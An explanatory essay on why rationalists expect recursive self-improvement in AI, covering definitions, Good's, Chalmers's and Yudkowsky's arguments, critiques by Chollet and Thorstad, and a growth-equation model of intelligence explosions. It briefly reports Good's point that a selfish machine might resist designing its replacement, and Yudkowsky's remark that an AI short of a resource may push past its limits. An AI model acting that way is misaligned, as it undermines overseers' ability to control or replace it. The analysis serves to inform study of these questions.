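# Why rationalists expect AI to improve itself recursively, and how the argument is misread

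## Who the rationalists are and what they mean by recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next round. Many people in the rationalist community expect AI to take over AI research in this way and to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, published a version of the idea in 1965, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the rationalist community, popularised the name from 2001 onwards. The idea remained a thought experiment for most of the time since 1965, because no AI could do much of an AI researcher's job. By 2026 AI models were writing code and running experiments at the companies that build them, and Anthropic, one of those companies, had begun to publish figures on how much of its research its models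 do.

### The community

Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* describes the rationalists as a community that works on how people can make good decisions and form true beliefs. Its members took a particular interest in AI from the start. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, launched a mailing list called SL4 in 2001 to discuss superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task), according to Futures Garden's *Rationalists* (2026), a critical primer on the movement. Around the same time he co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which worked for many years on how to keep such an AI under control. His essays of the late 2000s became the core of LessWrong, the forum where much of the community still argues. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, brought the community's ideas to more readers through his blogs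 Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten, and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company gradually hands its research over to its own models.

Many rationalists went to work in AI. Evan Hubinger, who came to Anthropic from MIRI, leads its work on alignment science (research on getting models to do what their developers intend). Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a hostile essay by a software engineer, places the community's alumni in the AI companies and the safety institutes and philanthropic organisations around them. Futures Garden traces the intellectual origins of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to the movement, which is too strong, since the methods these companies use grew out of academic machine learning. The wider public heard about all this in September 2026. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then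 Anthropic, resigned with a post warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within the decade. Duncan says the post got over a hundred million views in a day. Kanchwala, in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, reported that Coxon also accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI without enough caution. Two weeks later Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, explained the term RSI to Axios readers. Reporters had meanwhile found that Coxon's formative years included time in London's rationalist scene, and Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, wrote that the prominence of such people among those who fear AI gave him pause. Marshall considers the popular versions of rationalism and its sister movements absurd, but he added, correctly,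 that this would not show that AI is fine.

### How companies build a frontier model

To see where AI could help build AI, we need to know how it is built. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers that training adjusts. The company starts with data, largely text and computer code. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch a procedure adjusts the numbers so that the predictions would have been slightly better. In a later phase, the company gives the model tasks, such as programming problems, scores its attempts, and reinforces whatever led to the good ones. Training occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the computing power it uses is called the model's training compute.

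Algorithms include the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its numbers, and the way the company prepares and mixes its data. Better algorithms reach the same ability with less computing power, which researchers call greater algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. In their example, the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year. They acknowledge that this is a rough measure. It leaves out how well a model does anything besides predicting text, and a technique that helps a large model a lot may do little for a small one.

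Most improvements to the recipe come from trial and error. A researcher tries an idea on a small model, compares the result with the standard recipe, and then repeats the test on a larger model, where many gains disappear. Cunningham and colleagues note that companies often spend a large part of their computing power on these experiments. Someone therefore has to decide which ideas are worth testing, and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. Researchers call this judgement research taste.

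Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026, divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and monitoring the training run. Research covers choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. AI was first used for engineering. Until 2023 people at Anthropic wrote all the code themselves. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025 AI agents edited whole files, and by 2026 agents ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. In research, according to Anthropic, its model Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified, but is still far behind them at choosing what to aim for.

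Cunningham and colleagues diagram this process, with arrows running from inputs to outputs. A model's capability depends on algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data. Improvements in algorithmic efficiency come from human researchers, computing power for experiments and, now, the capabilities of existing models, which need computing power of their own to run. Better algorithms therefore make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop, and nearly all disputes about RSI are about how strong it is and whether it stays strong.

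Recursive self-improvement does not require a model to edit itself. Yudkowsky's early writing did dwell on a program that rewrites its own source code and becomes smarter, and the phrase "self-improvement" still suggests this. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is, a reasonable question about current practice. When Claude speeds up Anthropic's research, the usual result is a new network that Anthropic trains separately. The line of models improves, along with the company's methods and tools, and a "self" defined that broadly includes several thousand employees.

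### Two measures of ability

Two scales are commonly used to judge whether one AI model is better than another. One is the time horizon, measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems (and where Cunningham works). METR's staff collect tasks, mainly in software, and record how long skilled people need for each. They then give an AI model the same tasks and find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to Anthropic, the time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

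The hours in these numbers, which people often misread, are how long a task takes a human, so a model with a twelve-hour horizon might finish the task in twenty minutes. Anthropic's wording is inaccurate on this point when it reports METR as finding that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least sixteen hours. Anthropic also describes the measure as the length of tasks that models can "reliably" complete, which overstates a success rate of one half. The scale has a practical limit because somebody has to make and time the tasks, and METR placed Mythos Preview near the upper end of what it could measure without new ones.

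The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, addresses a different problem, which is that a benchmark, or standard set of test problems, is informative only for a while. Scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years, and then no longer distinguished strong models. Epoch pools many benchmarks and fits a statistical model that assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model an ability, choosing the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. Because the benchmarks overlap in which models took them, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if they never took the same test. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.

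An ECI score is a little like a temperature in Celsius. Differences between scores are meaningful, but the zero is arbitrary, so a model with twice the score of another is not twice as intelligent in any useful sense. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI for their own estimates but concede that both measures have flaws. They also separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to optimise AI systems, from "broad" ones that matter across the economy. An AI could become very good at making training code run faster and remain mediocre at running a hospital. A single number would hide that difference, which directly affects whether a fast loop inside an AI company would change much outside it.

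### What people call recursive self-improvement

In September 2026 the Associated Press found that the leading AI companies do not agree on what RSI means. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some apply the term to any feedback from AI that helps improve models, while others reserve it for AI that improves models fully autonomously. In the same article, developers say that RSI is approaching, while John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says that a kind of it has been going on for years. They could agree on all the facts and differ only in how they define the term.

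The loosest usage covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this would include almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. People use metal tools to make better metal tools, for example. They prefer to call this a "feedback loop", which they define as a system whose outputs today return as its inputs tomorrow, and they note that AI has had such loops for a long time.

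A narrower sense requires that AI help with AI research. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses this definition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and calls his use of the term very inclusive. One system helps make a second, which helps make a third, and so on. Humans may still do almost all of the work, or none of it. The AI may improve its own files or build a new system. Progress may explode, run faster by some fixed multiple, or speed up briefly and fizzle out. Ord finds minor examples as far back as 2016, when researchers used AI to find better procedures for training neural networks; in 2022 others used it to discover a faster way of multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which came out of a July 2025 workshop of experts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,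 describes the same process at the leading companies, where each generation of systems contributes to the next.

Favaro and Clark use a much stricter definition. For them, RSI means an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and by that definition Anthropic is "not there yet". The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 reports similar usage. It calls the growing delegation of research to AI "AI R&D automation", and gives RSI as the common name for full automation, when the process needs no human intervention. Scribner's definition for Axios is similar: an AI building better versions of itself without human guidance. Usage can differ even in accounts of the same company. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI speeding up AI research, and called that process recursive self-improvement.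 A month later, Favaro and Clark reserved the term for full autonomy.

There is a decent case for the strict definition. A definition that includes every programmer with a coding assistant is no help in deciding when a company needs stronger safeguards. For this reason, Jackson tries to separate routine AI development from RSI in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. But the strict definition turns a matter of degree into an event. A company could hand over nine tenths of its research to AI, and see progress speed up enormously, while truthfully reporting that RSI had not begun. Ord's broad definition avoids this problem and leaves "full automation of AI research" free to name the last stage, so the two terms are more useful together than either is alone. However, showing that RSI exists in Ord's sense only requires showing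 that AI helps with AI research, which few people now deny, and nothing about superintelligence follows from that.

Both of these definitions concern who does the work, but rationalists mostly care about what happens to the speed of progress. Cunningham and colleagues put the term RSI aside and look for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems are enough to make progress in AI capabilities accelerate without any growth in inputs from outside the loop, such as human labour and training compute. If a company stopped hiring and buying chips, and its models kept improving at a rising rate, the acceleration would be self-sustaining. If AI tools made every researcher twice as fast and the effect stopped there, progress would get a one-off boost that does not build on itself. Real companies keep hiring and buying chips, so a steepening line of ECI scores could reflect the loop, the extra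 computing power, or a mixture of the two.

Full automation of AI research and self-sustaining acceleration can each happen without the other. If AI did all the research but each discovery made the next one much harder to find, progress would slow down. People could also keep doing a share of the work permanently while the models' contribution grew fast enough to raise the rate of progress year after year. Cunningham and colleagues further distinguish between research that can be automated and research that has been. They call AI research *automatable* once AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. It may stay unautomated after that, because companies are slow to change or because a law keeps people in their posts.

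"Intelligence explosion" has two meanings. Good's 1965 paper used it for a run of machine improvement that would leave human intelligence far behind. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, a mathematical property of some growth equations. An AI that went from human level to a thousand times better at research within a year and then levelled off would meet Good's definition but not the economists'. Ord, who works with the same kind of equation, doubts that anyone in the field expects capabilities to actually become infinite; researchers treat the infinity as the point where the equation stops describing the world. Rationalists who predict an intelligence explosion generally mean it in Good's sense.

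### Four cases

The differences are easier to hold on to with examples. The table sorts four of them, two from ordinary computing and two from AI.

| Case | Feeds its own development | RSI in Ord's broad sense | Full automation of AI research | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler that compiles itself | Yes | No | No | No |
| A chip design program that runs on chips it designed | Yes | Only if the program is an AI and the chips serve AI | No | Not in the record so far |
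| An AI that writes most of a company's code | Yes | Yes | No | Possible, but does not follow |
| An AI that trains its successor unaided | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it also finds the improvements | Possible, but does not follow |

A compiler is a program that translates code written by people into instructions a processor can execute. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so each version can translate its own replacement. This process is recursive, but it doesn't improve the compiler by itself. The engineers who maintain GCC, a widely used compiler, build it with an existing compiler, then rebuild it twice, each time using the copy they just built, and check that the last two copies match. If rebuilding improved the compiler, the copies would differ. GCC improves only when someone thinks of a better way to translate code.

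Chip design has a stronger feedback loop. A modern processor contains billions of transistors, too many to arrange by hand, so engineers use design software that runs on the previous generation of chips. Faster chips let the software search through more layouts, which helps to produce faster chips. This has gone on for decades, and chips have improved rapidly. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Bloom and others on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, in which steady progress took ever more research effort. The semiconductor industry therefore had a powerful feedback loop that did not sustain its own acceleration. Chip design comes closer to Ord's definition when the design program is itself an AI. Google has used AlphaChip to arrange components on the chips that train its AI models, which meets the definition if hardware counts as part of AI research. Some early theorists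 did count it. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec, modelled an intelligence explosion in which AI labour speeds up the improvement of chips.

By May 2026, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code. This is clearly RSI in the broad sense, but it is not full automation, since people still choose the goals and judge the results. Whether it amounts to self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much it speeds up research, which can't be inferred from the share of code AI writes. Code is only one input to research, and a company can produce much more of it without learning much more about how to train models. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively calculate that the current loop is too weak to sustain acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

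Even an AI that trains its successor unaided might not set off an intelligence explosion. It might launch a training run, fix the faults that come up and deliver a finished model, all by following a recipe that people had worked out. The successor would then be no better than the recipe. Favaro and Clark's definition requires the AI to *design* its successor as well as develop it. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow if an AI did this and each new model was a real advance on the last. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not, if ideas become harder to find faster than the models become better at finding them, or if the loop runs short of something that the models cannot supply.

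## The argument, premise by premise

### Good's three sentences

Good (1965) made the argument in three sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind, making the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". People who quote the passage usually stop there. The longer version that Santa Clara University gives includes Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

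Good's three sentences start with a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything, so they describe what happens after people have built a superintelligence. Other parts of his paper discuss how people might build one, and he guessed, rather well, that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". The three sentences describe only one round of design, and Ord points out that the repetition is only implicit. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) explains why the first round should work. If people designed the first machine, and it is better than they are at designing machines, then it can design something better than anything people can design, and therefore better than itself. This leaves open how much better the second machine will be, how long the work will take, and whether the third machine will improve on the second by as much.

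Good also treated machine design as purely intellectual work, in which more intellect gives better designs. But if design takes months of experiments on expensive equipment, a cleverer designer may spend most of the time waiting for results.

Three years earlier, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had been more open about the obstacles. He imagined engineers first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then, for a small extra cost, of the baby Newton. They would teach this machine how it works and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. In a note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become impossible to organise, like some overgrown businesses, but he preferred the explanation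 that people are not cleverer because a bigger head would make them top-heavy. He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. An editor of the volume added that even a very good AI might make slow progress on some hard scientific problems.

Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He was badly wrong about when people would build the first machine, but the argument is about what happens after that.

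### What Yudkowsky and Chalmers added

Yudkowsky started the argument from a less capable machine than Good had. He recalled in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that he coined the term "seed AI" in 1998. He meant, roughly, a first system slightly better than people at solving problems in general, which would then start designing better ones. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) took up the problem that Good had left in a proviso and tried to specify a design that would make such an AI benevolent.

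In December 2008, during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky published *Recursive Self-Improvement*. According to the LessWrong wiki's summary, he argued that when a process that is good at improving other processes starts improving itself, it should either flatline or "FOOM" (rationalist slang for runaway improvement), and that progress at anything like a human pace is extremely unlikely. The intuition is that when each improvement helps produce the next, the gains either shrink or grow every round, and steady progress would need a fine balance between the two. Computer chips are a difficult case for this argument. They improved steadily for decades, but only because their makers kept adding researchers. Yudkowsky's dichotomy therefore applies, at most, to a process that improves itself without growing help from outside.

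Chalmers wrote for philosophers, who had mostly ignored the subject, and numbered his premises so that opponents would have to say which one they rejected. He defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, bans, lack of interest or anything else that stops a system from using its abilities.

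He supported the first step partly by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People have some foresight, so they should be able to do it faster. He supported the second step by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. Machine learning is one such method, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Sexual reproduction, by contrast, reliably produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses.

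The third step is Good's, and according to Chalmers it depends most on an assumption he called the proportionality thesis, which says that whenever a designer becomes more intelligent, its ability to design intelligent machines grows at least in proportion. If the thesis fails, a 10% increase might lead to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would still be more intelligent than its designer, as Good said, but the series would never get more than about 21% above its starting point. Chalmers considered the thesis perhaps the most promising place to attack the argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), which answered 26 contributions to a symposium on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on it.

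Chalmers also made the argument without relying on "intelligence", which many people doubt is a single thing. The argument needs one ability that can be used to create systems with more of that ability. Programming is an example, because a better programmer can write a system that programs better still. Other abilities will improve too, to the extent that they are correlated with the first. He found this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the capacity to be happy. This version suits the present debate much better than the original because it only requires an AI to be good at AI research, so nobody has to decide whether the AI is more intelligent than people overall.

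Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned the proportionality thesis into a question about investment. An AI puts some of its cognitive work into better algorithms, faster computers or more of them, and these make more cognitive work possible. He called the yield "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, though he denied that he was arguing by analogy. A chain reaction dies away if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average. In Fermi's pile the average reached 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes.

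Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities for AI. In the "intelligence fizzle", each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that reinvests its gains gets almost nothing back. In the "intelligence combustion", AI researchers join a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually. In the "intelligence explosion", AI uses its gains to make its own mind larger or faster, whereas people invented agriculture, science and computers but could not use them to improve their brains in this way. Yudkowsky defended the explosion, but he treated the size of the returns as an open problem and admitted that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI. He also noted that an AI that runs short of something may look for a way around the shortage, whereas the uranium in a reactor does not try to push the control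 rod back out.

### The argument in six premises

The argument has since spread well beyond the rationalists. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give one of the fullest recent statements, and their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They describe a mechanism with two parts. AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and this workforce then produces better systems, which enlarge it again. Spelled out, the case needs six premises:

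1. AI research is work that AI can learn to do.
2. AI workers can be copied and run fast, so research effort grows sharply.
3. More research effort yields better AI.
4. The returns to that effort do not fall fast enough to cancel the gain.
5. No other input blocks progress.
6. The ceiling on AI ability is not close to the human level.

If all six premises hold, AI will improve faster once it does the research than it did under human researchers, and it will far surpass the best of them before the acceleration ends. The premises don't imply a date or unlimited ability. They also don't imply that AI will become superhuman at medicine or politics, which requires Chalmers's further assumption that other abilities rise along with research ability. The fourth and fifth premises need to hold only for a while. Chan and colleagues accept that returns must eventually fall too low to sustain acceleration,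 because progress will run into computational and physical limits.

All six premises are empirical, although older writers often argued for them from definitions. In 1965 Good stated the first and left readers to supply nearly everything else, including whether workers can be copied, how large the returns are, and whether anything besides thought is needed.

The main reason to think AI can learn AI research is that researchers do nearly all of it on computers, and much of it has a clear measure of success, such as whether a model predicts text better after a change. AI companies also have more data on their own work than on anyone else's, and a strong commercial motive to automate it. The doubt is that part of the work may resist automation. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, explains how such a part limits improvements in algorithms, and the same arithmetic applies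 to research. If nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and one tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole becomes only ten times faster. Chan and colleagues concede that they have no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging problems from the company's own research that experienced staff could solve in hours or days. A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, so this objection limits the size of the effect more than it rules one out.

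The second premise is the easiest to quantify. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as it has chips for. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On one benchmark of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's daily output. OpenAI's capacity would then equal 20 million researchers, and they allow for a factor of ten either way. The leading companies now employ thousands. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models, which may well be wrong. It also uses all the chips OpenAI has for running models, leaving none to serve customers. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the capacity would still equal 200,000 researchers.

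The argument also assumes that adding millions of researchers would produce better AI. Chan and colleagues consider the reverse case and expect that progress would slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. This is good evidence that research effort matters at its present level, but weaker evidence that adding millions more researchers would help. Large numbers of researchers duplicate one another's work, and some problems have to be solved in order. Many mediocre researchers may also be no substitute for one genius, although in that case a smarter model would be worth more than its headcount suggests.

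The improvements also have to speed up further AI research. When a discovery halves the computing power needed to run a model, the company can run twice as many copies, which doubles the workforce. When a discovery makes the model smarter instead, someone has to judge how many extra researchers that is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the improvement, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

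The fourth premise restates Chalmers's proportionality thesis in economic terms, and sceptics have their best historical evidence against it. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty drugs approved in the United States; by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, and chip makers kept up their regular doublings only by increasing research effort to compensate. Thorstad adds that AI researchers cannot escape this slowdown, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

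He is probably right that ideas get harder to find, but the premise requires only that research effort grow faster than the difficulty does. Human effort has never been able to grow very fast. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They also cite estimates, with wide margins of error, that put the returns in three fields of AI research above the level at which progress accelerates.

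Historical evidence on a human scale is little help in judging the fifth premise. Software improvements can be used almost immediately, while better chips must first be made in a factory, so Chan and colleagues expect any explosion to start with software. Yet researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and models need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Training runs are another obstacle, since they can take three months or more however clever the people or machines doing the research are. This is the most vulnerable of the six premises, and Good's picture of design as pure thought hid it completely.

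Chalmers saw little reason to think that humans are at the ceiling of possible intelligence, or at a point from which no easy path leads upwards. Good made the same case from biology with his remark about top-heavy heads, since the limits on a brain carried by a human neck do not apply to a data centre. Thorstad replies that physical constraints always take hold eventually. The best chips already use transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and packing them more tightly makes them overheat. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits, but the premise requires only that they lie some distance above human intelligence. Evidence that chips are getting harder to shrink does not show that this distance is small.

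### Chollet's case that intelligence depends on its situation

François Chollet, the creator of the neural-network library Keras, rejected most of this argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always part of a broader system that includes a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can raise it by improving the brain alone. He noted that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not last more than a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems. He concluded from this that general intelligence does not exist and that all intelligence is specialised for some problem, such as being human.

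Yudkowsky's reply on MIRI's website answers the theorem convincingly. "All possible problems" includes a vast number of worlds without patterns, and we don't live in one of those. He used the example of guessing coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, so its estimate approaches the bias of any coin, and it soon does nearly as well as someone who knew the bias beforehand. A person will also notice if the coin simply alternates. These are real differences in generality, even though none of the three would beat chance in a world without patterns. Yudkowsky also observed that humans, unlike octopuses, can work on the Moon.

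His counterexample on culture was the game of Go. Human players learn from centuries of recorded games and from living masters. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with neither and became far stronger than any human in three days of playing against itself. The counterexample is striking but narrow, because a computer can play millions of games of Go at little cost and knows for certain who won each one. AI research is only partly like this. A researcher can measure exactly how well a new network predicts text, but only after paying to train it. Only Chollet's worry about experiments and other inputs therefore survives, and he would have done better to press it directly.

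Chollet also argued from the record of science. Science already improves itself, since discoveries give scientists better instruments, computers and mathematics, and far more people work in it than a century ago. Still, he wrote, it advances at a roughly linear rate. Yudkowsky had already responded to this kind of evidence in his 2013 paper, where he stressed that no discovery has let people redesign the brains that make discoveries. He also noted that human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he rightly called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". His point about brains is fair, but it weakens the optimist's use of history as much as the sceptic's. If researchers have never been able to upgrade themselves, we cannot learn from history how much they would gain by it, and the evidence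 will have to come from AI.

### Thorstad's case that the evidence is too thin

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants more than most critics. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes what is supposed to happen next. As he states the singularity hypothesis, its defenders expect a long period of accelerating growth to make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers this an extraordinary claim, one that is implausible at the outset and so needs very strong evidence. The AI progress of the past two years mainly supports a premise he was willing to concede, so it does not refute him.

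He shows how strong the claim can be with a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In this model, an AI's intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting value just before the eighteenth month, and then goes to infinity. Growth of this kind has misled people before. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and arrived at an infinite number of people by 2026.

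Thorstad is at his best when he examines the support Bostrom and Chalmers offered. Bostrom assumed that AI gets easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He supported this by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, when in fact the effort had grown enormously. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a small advantage in design ability had allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to do what he did.

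Another of Thorstad's arguments is less secure. He cites research by Thompson and others on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. But whether gains are linear depends on the scale. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers warned in 2010 that for almost any measure of intelligence on which the self-improvement argument works, there is another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. The loop depends on how much research the improved AI gets done, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

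Chan and colleagues do not cite Thorstad, but their paper works as a partial reply. They accept that ideas get harder to find and that a single missing input could stall progress, and they use estimates from data where Chalmers used an anecdote about Turing. They also claim less than Bostrom did. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less, and they describe the evidence for it as preliminary and mixed. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence has much less force against this claim than against the prediction of a mind a thousand times more intelligent than ours. He allows that falling research productivity may be no great threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. If the AI doing that research already matched the best human researchers, an advance of that size would be enough to put it above them.

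## When the feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

Once AI does AI research, each improvement adds to the research effort, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, leaving harder ones to find. Progress speeds up if the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty, and slows down if it doesn't. Economists had an equation for this long before anyone applied it to AI, and its implications can be worked out with school algebra.

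### The growth equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces better technology, and much of the recent work on intelligence explosions starts from it. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the equation is:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. If the exponent λ (lambda) were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as many improvements. Jones's model allows λ to be lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. With λ at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers yields only about 1.4 times as many improvements.

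The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives growth as a proportion of what is already there:

growth rate = L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is zero, a fixed staff produces the same percentage growth forever. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth the same staff can achieve. Any positive β makes progress slow down unless L keeps rising. Jones suggested that economies had avoided this slowdown because better technology supported a larger population, which included more researchers.

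AI offers a much quicker way to raise L. An improvement that halves the computing power a model needs lets the company run twice as many copies, so L rises in step with A even if the company buys no chips. With the number of chips fixed, A can take the place of L in the equation:

growth rate = A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ−β)

Each time A doubles, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the extra difficulty divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with no outside help. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, and if the two are equal, it stays constant and A grows exponentially.

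In this version, the AIs become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and the best strategy presumably mixes the two. The substitution also assumes that when training becomes more efficient, so does running the finished model, since more efficient training alone does not let a company run more copies.

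### A worked example

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If λ is 1.2, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.2 with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last: 12 months, then 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 and so on. If λ is 0.8, each takes about 1.15 times as long: 12 months, then 13.8, 15.8, 18.2. The table shows how many months efficiency takes to reach various multiples of its starting value.

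| Efficiency, compared with the start | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 32 times | 46 | 60 | 81 |
| 1,024 times | 70 | 120 | 242 |
| About a million times | 87 | 240 | 1,210 |

With λ at 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that even infinitely many would take a total of 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8706), or about 93 months. At that point the formula gives infinity. With λ at 0.8, growth never stops, but the millionfold improvement takes a century.

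A λ of 1.2 breaks the usual rule that crowding keeps λ at or below 1. But only the gap between λ and β affects the timing, so a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5 would give the same column of numbers.

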